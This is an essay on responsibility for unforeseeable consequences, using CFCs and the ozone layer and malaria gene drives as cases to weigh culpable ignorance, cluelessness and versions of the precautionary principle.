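A nurse who gives a patient the wrong pills because a pharmacist put them in the bottle has a good excuse, as long as she had no reason to check. In 1877 the English mathematician W. K. Clifford described a shipowner who has no such excuse. The owner suspects that his old ship needs repairs, but reminds himself of its many safe voyages until he sincerely believes it will survive another. It sinks, and the emigrants on board drown. Clifford holds the owner guilty of their deaths because he had no right to that belief,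 and adds that he would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely.

The American philosopher Holly Smith discussed a less dramatic case in 1983. A doctor gives a premature baby too much oxygen, which blinds it. He doesn't know the danger because he never read the medical journal that described it. When he treats the baby he is doing his best, so any blame must come from his earlier failure to read the journal. But a colleague who also didn't read it, and never happened to treat such a baby, seems to have been equally careless.

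Gideon Rosen, another American philosopher, argued that blame of this kind is rarer than people think. In his view, the doctor is to blame for his ignorance only if he was to blame for not reading. If he didn't realise that he ought to be reading, that was ignorance too, and he is to blame for it only if it came from an even earlier fault. Rosen thinks this search for earlier faults can end only with a person who knowingly did wrong, and such people are hard to identify. William FitzPatrick replied that the doctor is to blame if he could reasonably have been expected to know better and laziness or arrogance stopped him.

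FitzPatrick's standard is closer to how people judge professionals, and it suits organisations especially well. A chemical company may have no employee who ever decided to neglect a danger. But it has laboratories, so people can expect it to find out more about its products than the farmers who buy them, though the standard is vague about how much more.

### Jonas and the duty to know

Jonas thought that modern technology had raised the standard for how much people must know about the effects of their actions, because those effects now spread so far and last so long. He writes that knowledge "must be commensurate with the causal scale of our action". Someone who can alter the whole atmosphere would need to understand the whole atmosphere, and ignorance would no longer be an excuse.

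Jonas concedes that nobody can meet his demand for foresight, because the knowledge that lets people build things grows faster than the knowledge of what those things will do. If people can't have a duty to do the impossible, they can't have a duty to foresee everything. Jonas answers that recognising ignorance then becomes part of the duty to know. His demand is best understood as a duty to find out whatever they can and a duty not to act as if they knew the rest.

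The second duty gives some practical guidance. A company that admits it doesn't know where its product ends up should tell its customers and regulators so, and keep checking after the product goes on sale. But admitting ignorance doesn't settle whether to go ahead. Doing nothing also has effects that nobody can foresee, and a doctor who withheld every new vaccine until its most remote effects were known would let many children die.

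### What people knew about the ozone layer, and when

Chlorofluorocarbons show how making the same product can be blameless in one decade and hard to excuse in another. Refrigerators in the 1920s used gases such as ammonia and methyl chloride, which sometimes leaked and killed people. In 1928 the American chemist Thomas Midgley and his colleagues looked for a safe replacement and found one that was stable, barely toxic and wouldn't burn. Midgley demonstrated this in 1930 by inhaling some and blowing out a candle with it. He had checked for the dangers that people knew about. Scientists were only beginning to understand how ozone forms, and no instrument at the time could have detected the traces that later built up in the air.

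By the early 1970s the British scientist James Lovelock had an instrument sensitive enough to detect traces of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in the air. He measured them over the Atlantic, found them almost everywhere, and reported in 1973 that they posed no conceivable hazard. Factories were then making about 800,000 tonnes a year of the two main kinds. The same year Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina, two chemists in California, asked what eventually happened to the gases. In June 1974 they reported that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine, which destroys ozone.

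They worked this out in months, so a large manufacturer could have done the same, at least once Lovelock's instrument existed. It seems fair to criticise the manufacturers mildly for not asking where the gases went. They should have wondered, because the gases' main selling point was that they didn't break down.

After 1974 it became harder to excuse the damage as something no one could foresee. The US National Academy of Sciences largely supported the chemists in 1976, and the United States banned most spray cans that used the gases in 1978. DuPont, the largest manufacturer, had promised to stop production if credible evidence showed a threat to health, but it kept disputing the evidence. In May 1985 British scientists reported that spring ozone above their Antarctic station had fallen by about a third since the 1960s. No model had predicted a hole there because nobody had considered the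 reactions on icy cloud surfaces that it depends on. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, and DuPont announced in March 1988 that it would phase the gases out.

People can be responsible for a harm without foreseeing its exact form. Not having foreseen the Antarctic ozone hole is a poor excuse for a company that kept selling CFCs in 1980, because chemists had already warned it that the gases would damage the ozone layer and were wrong only about where and how fast. Similarly, an arsonist who expected to burn down one house is still to blame when the wind carries the fire to the next.

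### The Collingridge dilemma

In 1930 any government could have stopped the new chlorofluorocarbon (CFC) gases at almost no cost, but nobody had a reason to. By 1974, when researchers warned that CFCs could damage the ozone layer, the gases were in refrigerators, air conditioners, foam and spray cans around the world. David Collingridge, a British academic, described this pattern in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. Early on, a technology is easy to change, but people can't tell what is wrong with it. By the time they can, factories, jobs and habits depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive.

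Collingridge didn't think better forecasting would solve the problem, so he advised people to assume they would make mistakes and to prefer technologies whose faults show up quickly and are cheap to correct. This advice puts the admission of ignorance into practice. It would count heavily against stratospheric particles if people came to depend on them, and against a gene drive that spread across a continent before its side effects appeared.

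The dilemma is less severe in some cases than it sounds. Replacing the gases cost less than manufacturers had warned, partly because they began looking hard for substitutes only once a ban was likely. From 1974 to 1985, people lacked full proof of the harm but knew enough to act. The market was still growing in those years, so much of the later damage came from delay rather than from the dilemma.

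### Lenman's bandit

Even a company that did all the research anyone could ask of it would fail to foresee most of what its products eventually cause. In 2000 the philosopher James Lenman used this problem to argue against consequentialism, the view that whether an act is right depends only on its consequences. In his example, a bandit called Richard raids a village in what is now southern Germany around 100 BC. On a whim he spares a pregnant woman, who turns out to be a distant ancestor of Adolf Hitler. But killing her might have set off a chain of revenge and remarriage that led to an even worse tyrant.

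Most acts have remote effects of this sort. Delaying a stranger for a few seconds can change when a couple conceive, and so which child they have and everything that child does. MIT's *Notes on Lenman, “Consequentialism and Cluelessness”* (2009), a teaching handout, sets out an objection to the theory that rightness depends on all of an act's actual consequences. If the theory were true, nobody could tell whether even Hitler acted wrongly, since the Holocaust also changed who was born afterwards. But he plainly did act wrongly, so the theory must be false.

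One reply in the handout is that a later person's free choice breaks the causal chain, so Hitler caused the Holocaust and the bandit did not. This reply works well for the bandit but is less useful to engineers, because no later wrongdoer came between the spray cans and the damage to the ozone layer.

It is also doubtful that there are facts about where the other choice would have led. In *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, Alan Hájek (2024) considers someone who helps an old lady across the street instead of going to the pub. If the helper had gone to the pub, no particular child would definitely have been conceived next, because that would have depended on chance and on exactly when the helper walked in. He also imagines a psychopath who connects a doomsday device to the toss of a fair coin. It isn't true that billions of people would die if the psychopath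 did this, only that they might. The act is terrible because of the risk, so a sensible theory has to judge acts by the chances people take. Clifford's shipowner would be guilty on such a theory even if the ship reached port.

### Simple and complex cluelessness

In *Cluelessness*, which shaped most of the later debate, Hilary Greaves (2016) asks whether thinking in terms of probabilities removes the problem. The remote effects of an act can't be relied on to cancel out. If a great many effects are each as likely to be good as bad, the typical size of their total grows with the square root of their number. So the unforeseeable effects of helping the old lady probably matter more than the help itself.

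But they needn't affect the decision. For every story in which helping her leads to an extra dictator in the twenty-second century, there is an equally plausible one in which not helping her does. Greaves concludes that the two deserve equal weight, so they contribute nothing to the expected value, which is the average of the possible results weighted by their probabilities. She calls this simple cluelessness and considers it harmless.

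Critics object to the underlying principle that possibilities deserve equal weight when the evidence favours none of them. Someone who knows only that a book has a single-coloured cover could use the principle to give red a chance of one half, because the cover is either red or not, or one in ten, because her list has ten colours. Greaves agrees that the unrestricted principle fails, but points out that doctors rely on something like it whenever they interpret a trial. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that her distinction between simple and complex cases does not hold, and that the problem is worse than she thinks.

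Complex cluelessness arises when people have specific reasons to expect one option to be much better in the long run, other specific reasons to expect it to be much worse, and no clear way to weigh them. Her example is giving away bednets that protect children from malaria. Saving children changes the size of the population, but researchers disagree about whether it grows or shrinks, because parents whose children survive may have fewer children. People also disagree about whether a larger population would be good. These arguments don't cancel out, since the case for thinking the world has too many people isn't a mirror image of the case for thinking it has too few.

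Large-scale engineering nearly always falls into this second category. A gene drive that wiped out malaria-carrying mosquitoes would raise the same questions about population as bednets do, and also questions about the animals that eat mosquitoes and the diseases that might replace malaria. Solar geoengineering might prevent a famine, or it might give governments an excuse to keep burning coal.

### A worked example

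Suppose a project brings a guaranteed gain of 10 units and also changes the chance of some long-run good worth 1,000. Nobody knows by how much, only that the change lies between minus 2 and plus 2 percentage points. At the bottom of the range the project is worth 10 − 0.02 × 1,000 = −10, and at the top it is worth 10 + 0.02 × 1,000 = 30. Doing nothing is worth 0. The project breaks even if it lowers the chance by exactly one point.

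Many philosophers think that someone with evidence this poor should consider the whole range of probabilities instead of settling on one. Greaves explores this idea, and Andreas Mogensen's *Maximal cluelessness* (2019) combines it with the maximality rule. On that rule, one option is better than another only if it has the higher expected value under every probability in the range. Here the project has the higher expected value under some probabilities and the lower under others, so the rule allows people to go ahead or not.

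| Way of deciding | Value of the project | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Count only the certain gain | 10 | Go ahead |
| Best estimate of the change is 0 | 10 | Go ahead |
| Best estimate is minus 1.5 points | −5 | Don't |
| Judge each option by its worst case | −10 | Don't |
| Maximality rule | −10 to 30 | Either is allowed |
| Forbid any option that loses at some point in the range | −10 to 30 | Neither is allowed |

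Larger stakes make the certain gain matter less. If the long-run good were worth a million, lowering its chance by a thousandth of a percentage point would cancel the gain of 10. Mogensen thinks real choices are like this, because even a tiny change in the risk of human extinction might outweigh everything else. He compares bednets with a charity that grants wishes to seriously ill children. By one 2018 estimate, bednets saved a young child's life for about $4,500, while the charity spends about $7,500 on each wish. On his assumptions, a person who cares only about doing the most good isn't required to prefer the bednets.

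Mogensen presents the result as an unsolved problem and doesn't recommend giving to the wish charity. He admits that he can't prove that a reasonable person's range of probabilities must be so wide. He also describes an objection to the maximality rule by the American philosopher Adam Elga, which can be adapted to the project. Suppose a second project has the same certain gain, but its long-run effect is always the exact opposite of the first's. Each is worth between −10 and 30 alone, so the rule allows people to refuse each of them. But the two together are worth exactly 20 whatever happens, so it seems foolish to refuse both.

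The rule's verdict also depends heavily on where the range stops. If the worst case were minus 0.9 points instead of minus 2, the project would be worth at least 1 and people would have to go ahead. *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* similarly argues that no sharp line separates plausible from implausible probabilities, so an arbitrary choice about which extreme ones to include can settle the verdict. This is a strong objection to treating every point in the range as equally decisive.

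### Replies and what they cost

The easiest reply is to ignore the far future or give it much less weight. At a discount rate of 5 per cent a year, a good worth 1,000 a century from now is worth about 7.6 today. The project is then worth between 9.85 and 10.15, and the uncertainty practically disappears. But at the same rate, one death today matters as much as about 130 deaths a century from now, and most philosophers reject giving people less weight just because they live later. A manufacturer in 1974 could have used this method to dismiss much of the damage to the ozone layer.

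Another reply is to make the best estimate possible and act on it. Greaves thinks this may turn out to be correct, while Mogensen calls it naive. *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility* (Lewis 2023) treats the problem as one of fragile estimates, which new evidence could easily change. People have to choose somehow, and an estimate at least lets others see and criticise the reasoning. The weakness of this reply is that two careful engineers who put the change at minus 0.8 and minus 1.2 points would value the project at 2 and −2, and neither could show that the other was wrong.

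Some people prefer to follow moral rules. In *Consequentialism and the Problem of Evil* (2015), the American philosopher and theologian William Lane Craig responds to the bandit story by saying that people can know murder is wrong without looking into the future. That is surely right about the bandit, but few engineering projects resemble murder, and Greaves points out that any plausible moral theory gives consequences some weight. Mogensen and William MacAskill argued in 2021 that almost everything people do leads to harm that would not otherwise have happened, because it changes who is born and who meets whom. If those remote harms count as harms a person has done, a strict rule against causing harm would forbid nearly every ordinary action. Defenders of the distinction between doing and allowing harm therefore have to explain why these harms don't count, perhaps because nobody could have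 foreseen them.

People can also favour options that teach them something. Suppose the change in the example is equally likely to be minus 2 or plus 2 points. Going ahead without knowing which is worth 10 on average. If a pilot study revealed which it was, people could drop the project if it was worth −10 and keep it if it was worth 30, for an average of 15, so the pilot would be worth up to 5.

This calculation assumes that the possibilities are already on the list. *Unintended Consequences* (2026) models someone who knows that the list may be incomplete. She can't say what is missing, but for each action she guesses how likely it is to produce a result that none of her theories could explain, and how good or bad it would be to have to rethink everything. This makes Jonas's idea of admitting ignorance somewhat more precise. Midgley couldn't have listed ozone destruction among the risks in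 1930, but he might have guessed that a gas that hardly ever breaks down was more likely to cause surprises than one that rain washes out within a week.

Learning from small trials also has limits, since a small release of chlorofluorocarbons would not have revealed the ozone loss over the Antarctic. But where a trial would reveal the relevant effect, this seems the best of these replies, because it doesn't require people to agree on an estimate first.

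Greaves is unsure how much complex cluelessness should worry anyone. Choosing a career or deciding whether to have children has the same structure, and most people make these decisions without feeling paralysed. Perhaps engineers should live with the same discomfort. But someone who picks the wrong career mostly harms themselves, whereas much of the harm from a bad gene drive would fall on people who had no say in it.

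### What a court expects states to know

Courts have to rule on responsibility before philosophers agree on what people ought to foresee. In 2023 the United Nations General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice what states must do about the climate and what the legal consequences are if they fail, including for "future generations" (United Nations, 2025). A record number of states and organisations took part, according to the *Summary report, 23 July 2025* (2025) from IISD, a research institute that follows environmental negotiations. The court's unanimous opinion is advisory, so it isn't directly binding, but it carries great authority.

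The court applied an old duty, that a state must not let activities on its territory seriously damage the environment elsewhere. One of the precedents it cited is the Trail Smelter arbitration, over a Canadian smelter whose fumes damaged farms in the United States. States must act with due diligence, but they don't have to succeed. A University of Auckland commentary quotes the court as defining due diligence as using "all means reasonably available to them" to prevent the harm as far as possible. The court called the standard for greenhouse gases "stringent". Its requirements depend on the current science and on what a state can afford, so a rich country has to do more than a poor one.

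This is roughly FitzPatrick's standard applied to governments. A state can't plead ignorance of what it could have learned by reading the available science or assessing a project's effects in advance, but it isn't at fault for what nobody could have found out. The standard is less demanding than Jonas's because it requires reasonable effort, not knowledge as extensive as the action's effects.

The International Court of Justice's *Obligations of States in respect of Climate Change* (2025) traces the most relevant international efforts to identify the risks between 1968 and 2015, from the General Assembly's decision to hold a conference on the human environment through the creation of the UN's climate science panel in 1988 and beyond. A government would struggle to claim that it first learned of the problem in the 2000s. But the judges weren't ruling on any particular country, so later courts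 would have to decide when each one should have known. A state seeking compensation would also have to show a sufficiently direct and certain causal link between another state's breach and its own losses. A flooded island may be able to show this, but the bandit's distant victims could not.

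## Precaution when an action cannot be undone

A government can do all the research that due diligence requires and still not know whether a project will cause serious damage. Some projects can't be stopped once they begin. For example, biologists who released an insect that spread its own altered genes through a wild species might be unable to recall it. Several rules exist for how cautious to be in such cases, and they often differ on whether leaving things as they are counts as the safe choice.

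### Jonas's heuristics of fear

Jonas thought that fear could be a heuristic, a method of finding something out. People seldom think about how much they value clean water until something threatens it. Franzini Tibaldeo (2015), in *The Heuristics of Fear*, quotes Jonas's explanation that "we know much sooner what we do not want than what we want". Jonas concluded that moral philosophers should consult people's fears before their wishes. Few people naturally dread what will happen to strangers in two hundred years, so he thought everyone had a duty to imagine the distant effects of their technology and let themselves be moved by what they imagine.

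Jonas's 1979 book offers several reasons for giving priority to "the Bad over the Good Prognosis" when forecasts conflict. Evolution works by small steps and can withstand many mistakes, while engineers take a few enormous steps and may not get a chance to correct a bad one. People also tend to become locked into the technologies they use, as the Dutch did with drainage. Finally, evolution has already produced beings capable of judgement and responsibility, and Jonas thinks no improvement would be worth the risk of losing them.

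Jonas also compares technology to gambling. Everyone sometimes gambles with other people's interests, because most actions affect someone else. But Jonas denies that anyone may stake everything other people have to make things better. A leader may risk the nation's existence in a war to save it from destruction, but not in a war to make it greater. He thinks nobody may ever risk the existence of humanity, since future people can't agree to the bet.

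Giving priority to the bad forecast is convincing for a technology that might kill everyone. It is much less convincing for smaller dangers, where both acting and not acting usually have a bad forecast. A patient who refuses surgery because it might go wrong has given priority to the bad forecast about the operation and ignored the one about the tumour.

### Whether fear invites tyranny

In his 1979 book, Jonas also asks whether autocratic rulers might need what Plato called a "noble lie", a myth told to citizens for their own good. Dinneen (2014), in *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'*, collects critics' reactions to these passages. Marianna Gensabella Furnari, for instance, calls the appeal to a lie self-contradictory, since it would force on people a responsibility that has to come from their own freedom.

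Dinneen defends Jonas by arguing that he was applying his own method when he described tyranny as a possible future, to frighten readers into changing their habits while they still had a choice. That may well be why he raised the subject, but the method is still dangerous. If fears come first, whoever decides which fears the public hears about gains a great deal of power. A noble lie would also defeat the purpose, because people who don't know what is true can't tell which precautions would help.

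Coronel Tarancón (2023), in *La sabiduría del temor*, distinguishes rational fear, which rests on scientific evidence, from the paranoid fear that feeds authoritarian politics. He describes an "eco-authoritarian dilemma" in which voters won't tolerate the measures needed to protect the environment. He thinks voters would accept these measures as the lesser evil if they had an accurate picture of the disaster. The Montreal Protocol supports his view, since elected governments adopted it without deceiving the public. His answer is less helpful when scientists disagree about how likely the disaster is.

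### The precautionary principle, weak and strong

The precautionary principle is a family of rules that call for protective action before anyone has proved that a serious harm will happen. According to Dinneen, scholars generally credit Jonas with its theoretical foundation, though he never used the phrase. West German officials were already applying a similar idea to air pollution in the early 1970s.

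Governments adopted the best-known weak version of the precautionary principle in the Rio Declaration, at a United Nations conference in 1992. Under the declaration, where damage might be serious or irreversible, governments should not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. This takes away an excuse that DuPont used when it kept disputing the evidence about the ozone layer. But the rule doesn't settle how much evidence is enough, and a government can comply while deciding that every available measure costs too much.

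Activists, scientists and lawyers who met at the Wingspread conference centre in Wisconsin in 1998 called for a stricter rule. Under their statement, a threat to health or the environment warrants precautions even if the harm would be neither serious nor irreversible. The people who propose an activity also bear the burden of proof, so the public does not have to show that it is dangerous. Many countries already treat new medicines in a similar way, requiring companies to provide evidence that a drug is safe and effective before selling it.

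### Sunstein's objection

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein accepts the weak version. In his 2005 book *Laws of Fear*, he argues that the strong version fails because it forbids everything:

1. The strong version forbids any option that might cause serious harm until someone proves it safe.
2. Almost every option might cause serious harm, including regulation and doing nothing.
3. So the strong version forbids almost every option.

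One of his examples is a ban on the insecticide DDT, which protects birds but can leave people in poor countries more exposed to malaria. The 2001 treaty that restricts DDT still allows countries to use it against disease. A regulator who holds back a heart drug for more tests faces the same problem, because some patients avoid its side effects while others die of heart disease while they wait for it. Under the Wingspread statement, people should examine all the alternatives, including taking no action, but the statement has no rule for choosing between two that both threaten harm.

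Sunstein thinks many people find the strong version of the precautionary principle helpful because they mind losses more than missed gains and trust nature too much. As a result, they worry about a drug's risks and overlook the disease it would treat.

A defender could make the strong version of the precautionary principle give definite answers by applying it only to new activities, so that nobody has to prove inaction safe. But this restriction relies on the distinction between doing harm and allowing it. That distinction does little to excuse a health ministry that allows harm, because preventing disease is its job.

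### How Gardiner and Steel repair the principle

Stephen Gardiner argued in 2006 that the principle has a defensible core, a rule called maximin, which tells people to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The economist John Harsanyi had attacked this rule with the case of a New Yorker who has a bad job at home and the offer of a good one in Chicago. Taking the good job means flying there, and the plane might crash, so maximin recommends keeping the bad job. Gardiner replies that maximin suits only some situations, and he takes most of the conditions from the political philosopher John Rawls:

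1. Nobody has reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
2. The people deciding care little about gaining more than the cautious option guarantees.
3. The other options have outcomes that these people can't accept.
4. The outcomes under consideration are realistic.

The job offer fails the first two conditions, since planes are known to crash very rarely and a good job is worth a lot. Gardiner's version therefore avoids Harsanyi's objection. It also avoids most of Sunstein's, because it does not apply to ordinary choices. It has difficulty when the cautious option is also terrible, because people then care a lot about doing better than the minimum that option guarantees.

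The philosopher Daniel Steel wanted a principle that covers more cases. In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), he requires precautions to be proportionate, meaning consistent and efficient. A precaution is consistent if the version of the principle that recommends it does not also forbid it. It is efficient if it is the least costly of the consistent precautions.

A rule to prevent any disaster that scientists can't rule out would support a carbon tax, because warming might be catastrophic, but it would also forbid the tax, because the tax might cause an economic collapse. On Steel's approach, the rule should require better evidence of the danger. Scientists understand how carbon dioxide warms the planet, while there is little evidence that a moderate tax would wreck an economy, so a rule with a higher standard of evidence supports the tax without forbidding it. A critic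 may object that people can adjust the standard until they get the answer they want. This is harder when they must apply the same standard to the side effects of their own precaution.

### What waiting is worth

Ordinary calculation can also justify caution, without any special principle. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and independently Claude Henry, showed that postponing an irreversible decision can be worthwhile when people expect to learn more.

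Suppose that releasing a new organism would gain 100 with probability 0.9 and lose 600 with probability 0.1. The expected value is 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 600 = 30, so people who had to choose now or never should release it. If they can wait until they know whether the release would be harmful, the delay cuts the gain to 80 but lets them avoid a bad release, so waiting is worth 0.9 × 80 = 72.

| Option | If the release is good (0.9) | If it is bad (0.1) | Expected value |
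|---|---|---|---|
| Release at once | 100 | −600 | 30 |
| Wait until the truth is known | 80 | 0 | 72 |
| Release at once, with damage limited to 20 | 100 | −20 | 88 |
| Wait, learn nothing, then release | 80 | −600 | 12 |
| Never release | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Waiting gives up 20 in nine cases out of ten, an average loss of 18, and avoids a loss of 600 in the tenth, an average gain of 60. If people could limit the damage to 20, releasing at once would be worth 88 and waiting would be a mistake. With these numbers, immediate release is better whenever the damage would be less than 180.

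Waiting is also better than releasing at once only if people learn enough from it. A study that missed some bad releases would still be worth the delay if it caught more than 30 per cent of them. The size of the risk matters too. If the chance of a bad release were 2 per cent instead of 10, releasing at once would be worth 86 and waiting only 78.4.

Someone who is clueless about the long-run effects doesn't have these probabilities, but can still use the calculation to see which questions matter most, such as whether the damage would be reversible and whether a trial would reveal it.

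### How a gene drive spreads

*Anopheles* mosquitoes spread malaria parasites from person to person through their bites. A mosquito has paired chromosomes and passes on one from each pair, so a gene on only one of the two reaches about half the offspring. A gene drive is a genetic change designed to reach more than half. The usual kind carries instructions for a protein that cuts DNA and for a guide that leads the protein to a specific spot.

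In the cells that produce eggs or sperm, the protein cuts the partner chromosome at that spot. The cell repairs the break by copying the other chromosome, including the drive. Both chromosomes now carry the drive, so nearly all the offspring inherit it (more than 90 per cent, according to GeneBites' *Decoding Life*, 2026).

Suppose that the copying always works, the drive doesn't harm its carriers and the mosquitoes mate at random. If the drive starts on 1 per cent of the relevant chromosomes, 99 per cent lack it. A mosquito can pass on a chromosome without the drive only if it inherited one from each parent, so the share without it falls to 0.99 × 0.99 in the next generation and is squared again in each later one. After eight generations, which take less than a year, the drive is on about 92 per cent of the chromosomes. An ordinary gene that gave no advantage would still be on about 1 per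 cent.

Gene drives can reduce the number of mosquitoes. In 2018 Kyros Kyrou and colleagues reported a drive that disrupted a gene called *doublesex*. Females that inherited two copies of the disrupted gene could neither bite nor lay eggs, and two caged populations died out within 7 to 11 generations.

Another use of gene drives is to stop mosquitoes from carrying malaria without killing them. *Gene-drive-capable mosquitoes suppress patient-derived malaria in Tanzania* (2026) describes a strain that scientists engineered there and tested under containment. It strongly inhibited parasites taken from naturally infected children. The strain can't spread a drive on its own because the cutting protein must come from a second strain. In Imperial College London's *Imperial-led project brings gene-drive mosquitoes closer to reality in Africa*, Dickson Lwetoijera of Tanzania's Ifakara Health Institute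 says it is the first such strain that African scientists have developed in Africa.

### Deaths during the delay and risks across borders

Malaria killed an estimated 634,000 people in 2025, including about 464,000 children under five, according to a World Health Organization (WHO) statement that allAfrica (2026) republished. Nobody knows how many of these deaths a gene drive would prevent. If it prevented one in ten, delaying it by five years would lead to about 317,000 more deaths at the present rate.

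In *Mosquitoes are a choice*, Maya Rosen (2026) argues that the technology to end mosquito-borne disease already exists and that people only need to be brave enough to use it. But bravery is an odd thing to ask of the developers, since most of the risk would fall on other people.

Ecologists worry about the animals that eat mosquitoes. Dialogue Earth's *Uganda weighs a radical malaria fix* quotes a warning that these predators may decline or change their diet, with effects that spread through the ecosystem. In 2019 Matilda Collins and colleagues reviewed the evidence on *Anopheles gambiae*, the main target, and found no predator that depended heavily on it. That makes a collapse unlikely, but nobody can observe the effects of removing the species beforehand.

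A drive could also do harm by failing. Some mosquitoes may have mutations that stop the protein from cutting, and their descendants could replace the rest. People who live with malaria build up partial immunity and lose it when the disease goes away. If a drive stopped working after ten years, malaria might return to people who were more vulnerable than before. Think Global Health's *As Malaria Spreads Africa Needs Data on Gene Edited Mosquitos* adds that several species spread malaria in Africa, so a drive that works against one might achieve little where other species do most of the biting.

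Mosquitoes also cross borders. In 2019 Diana Huestis and colleagues reported catching malaria mosquitoes 40 to 290 metres above villages in Mali, and estimated that the wind could carry them up to 300 kilometres in a night. A country that released a self-spreading gene drive would probably be making the decision for its neighbours too, just as a country that cooled the climate would be making it for everyone.

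In 2018 the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity called on governments to take a precautionary approach to gene drives. Under their decision, governments should consider releases, even experimental ones, only after assessing the risks case by case and taking steps to limit the harm. They should obtain the consent of indigenous peoples and local communities where appropriate. The decision doesn't give neighbouring countries a veto.

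Conservationists are divided over a moratorium on engineering wild species. In 2025, the members of the International Union for Conservation of Nature rejected one and adopted a policy on synthetic biology instead, according to EnviroNews Nigeria's *Reactions as IUCN Congress votes to adopt Policy on Synthetic Biology*.

### Burkina Faso's halt and the state of the trials

Nobody has yet released a gene-drive mosquito in Africa. Target Malaria, an international research group with funding from the Gates Foundation, came closest to preparing for a release. It began work in Burkina Faso in 2012, released sterile male mosquitoes there in 2019, and planned to move in stages towards a gene drive.

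Two national agencies approved the next stage in July 2025, according to Target Malaria (2025), and the villages concerned agreed to it. On 11 August the researchers released about 16,000 male mosquitoes in the village of Souroukoudingan. Kupferschmidt (2025) explains in *After ‘humiliating’ raid, Burkina Faso halts ‘gene drive’ project to fight malaria* that scientists had modified the mosquitoes to father almost only sons. The mosquitoes carried no gene drive, so ordinary inheritance should gradually have removed the change from the wild population.

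A week later the authorities told the team to stop, and on 22 August the research ministry ended the whole project. APA News' *Burkina Faso ends flagship malaria project* (2025) reports that a Burkinabè coalition that monitors biotechnology had strongly criticised the release. The ministry sealed the buildings that held the mosquitoes and said it would destroy the remaining samples. *Burkina* (Patinvoh, 2025) reports that the ministry gave no reasons. The decision may have had little to do with the mosquitoes, since the country's military rulers had also put pressure on other foreign-funded organisations.

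Target Malaria is still doing preparatory work in Uganda with mosquito strains that carry no gene drive, but it plans no releases there for now. Equatorial Guinea is considering gene drives with University of California researchers. In Tanzania, scientists at the Ifakara Health Institute hope to run Africa's first gene-drive trial by 2029, according to Nation's *Gene drive mosquitoes set for 2029 release to fight malaria*.

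### How each rule decides the case

The rules give different answers about releasing a self-spreading drive today, partly because they treat continuing malaria differently.

| Rule | Verdict on a release now | How it treats continuing malaria |
|---|---|---|
| Jonas, applied to any serious harm | Against | Ignores it, unless the forecast of deaths also counts as a bad one |
| Jonas, applied only to humanity's survival | None | Not relevant |
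| Rio Declaration | Permits limits but doesn't require them | Leaves it out, because the rule covers environmental damage |
| Wingspread statement | Against, because nobody can prove it safe | As the safe default, or else the rule forbids waiting too |
| Maximin without conditions | Against, if the worst release would be worse than malaria | As a bad but known outcome |
| Gardiner | None where malaria is common | As possibly unacceptable |
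| Steel | Against a permanent ban, and for trials in stages | As a well-proven harm |
| Value of waiting | Wait, if research can reveal the damage | As a cost that grows with the delay |

Gardiner's conditions give different results in different countries. Algeria has been officially free of malaria since 2019 and has little to gain from a gene drive, so it might reasonably use maximin. Its neighbour Mali has millions of cases a year, so the second condition clearly isn't met there. Science News' *Who decides whether to use gene drives against malaria-carrying mosquitoes?* reports that the European Union has already rejected the use of gene drives in its territory because they might change ecosystems forever. Europe gives up almost nothing by refusing, because it has hardly any malaria to prevent.

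Steel's test counts against a permanent ban on releasing a gene drive. If a merely plausible harm is enough to rule out an action, the risk to ecosystems rules out the release, but the deaths a drive might have prevented also rule out the ban. A higher standard of evidence removes the objection to the release but keeps some of the objection to the ban, because malaria certainly kills people. That standard doesn't justify an immediate release either, since nobody has shown that a drive works in the wild. Staged trials that can stop at any point pass the test most easily.

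Considering the value of waiting leads to the same advice for a different reason, and it makes the halt in Burkina Faso look like a mistake. The project's mosquitoes had no gene drive, so the release was largely reversible, and it was meant to teach researchers what they needed to know before releasing anything permanent. A country that stops such research suffers the losses from delay without gaining the knowledge. In the worked example, stopping the research lowers the value of waiting from 72 to 12, or to zero if the country never releases anything.

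However, tests in cages and with mosquitoes that carry no drive can't show how a drive affects a whole region. Only releasing the drive would show that, and by then it might be too late to remove it. Releasing it on an island would help, because the sea slows the spread. A drive that fades out after some generations would also help, as limiting the damage to 20 does in the example. But it would probably achieve less, because people would have to release it repeatedly. If this design cut the gain from 100 to less than about 82, waiting would again be the better choice.

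### Malaria is not a natural baseline

In the worked example, zero stands for a world in which malaria continues as before. If zero instead stood for a world without the malaria that the drive would prevent, never releasing would be worth −100, releasing at once −70, and waiting −28. The ranking would stay the same, and so would maximin's, because every outcome drops by 100. But the strong precautionary principle depends on which options threaten harm, and doing nothing now clearly does, so the principle's verdict changes with which world people treat as normal.

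People have changed malaria a great deal, though it is easier to treat the disease as normal if one thinks of it as part of nature. Decades of spraying have favoured mosquitoes that survive insecticides, and drugs have favoured parasites that survive treatment. *Anopheles stephensi*, a mosquito that thrives in cities, recently reached Africa from Asia. Some countries have eliminated the disease. China had as many as 30 million cases a year in the 1940s and has been officially free of malaria since 2021. The United States eliminated it in the early 1950s with the help of DDT and drained wetlands, and neither country had to prove beforehand that its methods were safe.

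That history makes it unfair for countries that removed their own malaria to ask African countries to wait without sharing the cost. It doesn't show that a gene drive is safe, and some of the older methods did lasting damage. In 2024 the world spent 3.9 billion dollars fighting malaria, against a target of 9.3 billion. Spending the missing 5.4 billion on nets, drugs and vaccines would save lives, including children's, during the research and whether or not a drive ever works.
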